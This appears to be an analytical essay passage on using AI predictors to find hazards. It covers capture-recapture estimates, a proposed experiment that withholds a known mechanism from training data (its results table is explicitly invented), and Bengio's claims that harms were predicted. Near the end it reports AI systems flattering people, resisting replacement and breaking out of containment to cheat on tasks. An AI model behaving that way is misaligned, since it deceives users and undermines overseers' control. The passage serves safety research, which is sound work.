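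A separate panel could judge those 36 entries without knowing where they came from. Suppose it accepts 6 and rejects 30. The 6 are the most valuable result, even though the recall was mediocre, because they show that the model can fill gaps in an expert list. The 30 can do harm, since Slovic and colleagues note that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make people think it more probable, whatever the evidence. The panel may also reject a real hazard because it sounds strange.

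Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some twice, and the same method works for lists. The model found 67.5% of the experts' hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, then its 60 valid entries are 67.5% of the total, and the total is

$$\frac{80 \times 60}{54} \approx 89$$

The two lists together contain 86 hazards, so about three are missing from both.

This calculation assumes that the model and the experts search independently, but they do not. The model learned about hazards largely from what experts wrote, so both will tend to find the well-known ones. Suppose the plant has another 30 hazards, or another 300, that nobody has described. Neither list would include them, so the overlap would stay at 54 and the estimate at 89. Adding a second language model with similar training data would not help much, since it would probably miss the same hazards. Accidents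 are a fairer sample than a second list because they can have causes that nobody has written down, and Good-Turing estimates use this fact.

A model that writes hazard analyses is also a new source of mistakes, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a form of STPA to the analysis tool.

### A test that withholds a mechanism

Past accidents would make a better standard than an expert list if the model had not read about them. A language model asked about the Fukushima plant will mention tsunamis because it has seen the accident reports. To find out whether a predictor can do without such hindsight, researchers could remove a known mechanism from its training data and check whether its harm estimates stay cautious. The following design is a proposal:

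1. Choose a mechanism that people understand well, such as floodwater disabling electrical equipment.
2. Remove every account of it from the training data, including warnings and any design rules that exist because of it.
3. Train one predictor on the remaining data and another on the complete data.
4. Ask both for the probability of harm from actions that trigger the mechanism, from harmless actions that are just as unfamiliar, and from harmless familiar actions.

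The harmless unfamiliar actions are there because a predictor can pass the rest of the test in two very different ways. These are invented results:

| Predictor | Action triggers the mechanism | Harmless, unfamiliar action | Harmless, familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the complete data | 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Lacks the mechanism but works it out | 15% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Lacks the mechanism but is wary of novelty | 5% | 5% | 0.01% |
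| Lacks the mechanism and notices nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With a limit of 1%, a guardrail would block the dangerous action in the first three cases. In the third, it would also block harmless new actions, so people would be safer but would give up most of what is new. That may be worthwhile, but blocking most new actions is different from noticing the missing cause.

The hard part is deciding how much information about the mechanism to remove. A few overlooked sentences could reveal it, such as a rule that generators must stand above ground level, which suggests floods. But if the researchers remove everything about water, nobody could reasonably infer the danger from what remains.

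They could avoid this by using a simulated world in which they control all the records. A simple example is the exploding bandit with a hidden eleventh feature. But a predictor with a fixed list of 1,024 hypotheses would be mathematically certain to fail there, so the experiment would be useful only for testing a system that writes its own hypotheses.

Researchers could also test a predictor on historical cases. Slovic and colleagues mention that the insecticide DDT was in widespread use before scientists had considered its side effects. Researchers could train a predictor only on text from before scientists studied those effects, then ask it about the dangers of spraying DDT everywhere. There is much less old text than new, so the predictor would be weaker and might miss the dangers for that reason alone.

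The same test could show whether capability helps. If larger predictors inferred more of the withheld mechanisms, that would support the Scientist AI researchers' hopes. But larger predictors could also do worse, because a small network may give a cautious estimate due to its imprecision, while a larger one may come closer to a posterior that lacks the mechanism and so give a lower risk estimate with more confidence.

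If a predictor stayed cautious for each of 60 withheld mechanisms, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 5%. That bound applies only to mechanisms like those 60, and researchers can only withhold mechanisms that somebody has discovered. The remaining data will usually contain close relatives of a withheld mechanism. For example, a predictor trained without any reports of floods would still have been trained on reports of leaking roofs, short circuits and ships' engine rooms. A mechanism unlike any known one has no such relatives, so success with floods is little evidence that the predictor would stay cautious when faced with one.

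Researchers could partly test this by withholding larger and larger families of causes from the predictor: first floods, then all water damage, then every case in which one event disabled two machines. If the predictor stopped being cautious after the first step, there would be no reason to expect it to handle less familiar causes. Caution that lasted through every step would be the best available evidence that it could handle causes nobody knows, but that conclusion would still be an extrapolation.

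### Harms that researchers predicted

Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published in October, that most of the harms now appearing in leading models "have been predicted for years or even decades by AI researchers".

If so, this is encouraging for the Scientist AI, because a predictor can read a published warning and include it among its hypotheses. Bengio had described some of the mechanisms he has in mind a month earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Training on human approval rewards flattery. Staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any other goal, so a system may resist replacement even if nobody gave it that aim. He wrote this explanation after the incidents it covers, but he also means it to help anticipate what comes next. It implies that such behaviour could become more severe as AI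 improves unless developers change how they train it, and later incidents can test that.

The letter gives no count to support "most". A fair count would need dated predictions, including those that failed, and a list of harms that someone compiled without looking at the predictions. Researchers who together predicted 1,000 kinds of harm might well have covered nine of the ten that occurred, but a developer reading their papers beforehand would not have known which nine to prepare for. The count would also leave out any harm that people haven't noticed yet. A broad prediction, such as that AI systems will resist human control, can match many incidents without identifying how any of them happened.

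Even an excellent record for researchers as a group would not show that a particular risk model contained the mechanism. In the same letter, Bengio admits that for a long time he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. If he had written a risk assessment in those years, he might have left the danger out or given it a negligible probability, although he knew of it and other researchers had already described it.

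A predictor trained on the scientific literature would learn from both the warnings and the dismissals. Even if it treats each only as evidence about the person who wrote it, as Bengio's design intends, it still has to estimate how much weight the warnings deserve. Researchers could test this with another historical cutoff by training a predictor on text up to 2015, asking it how likely future AI agents are to break out of containment to cheat on a task, and comparing its answer with what happened in 2026.
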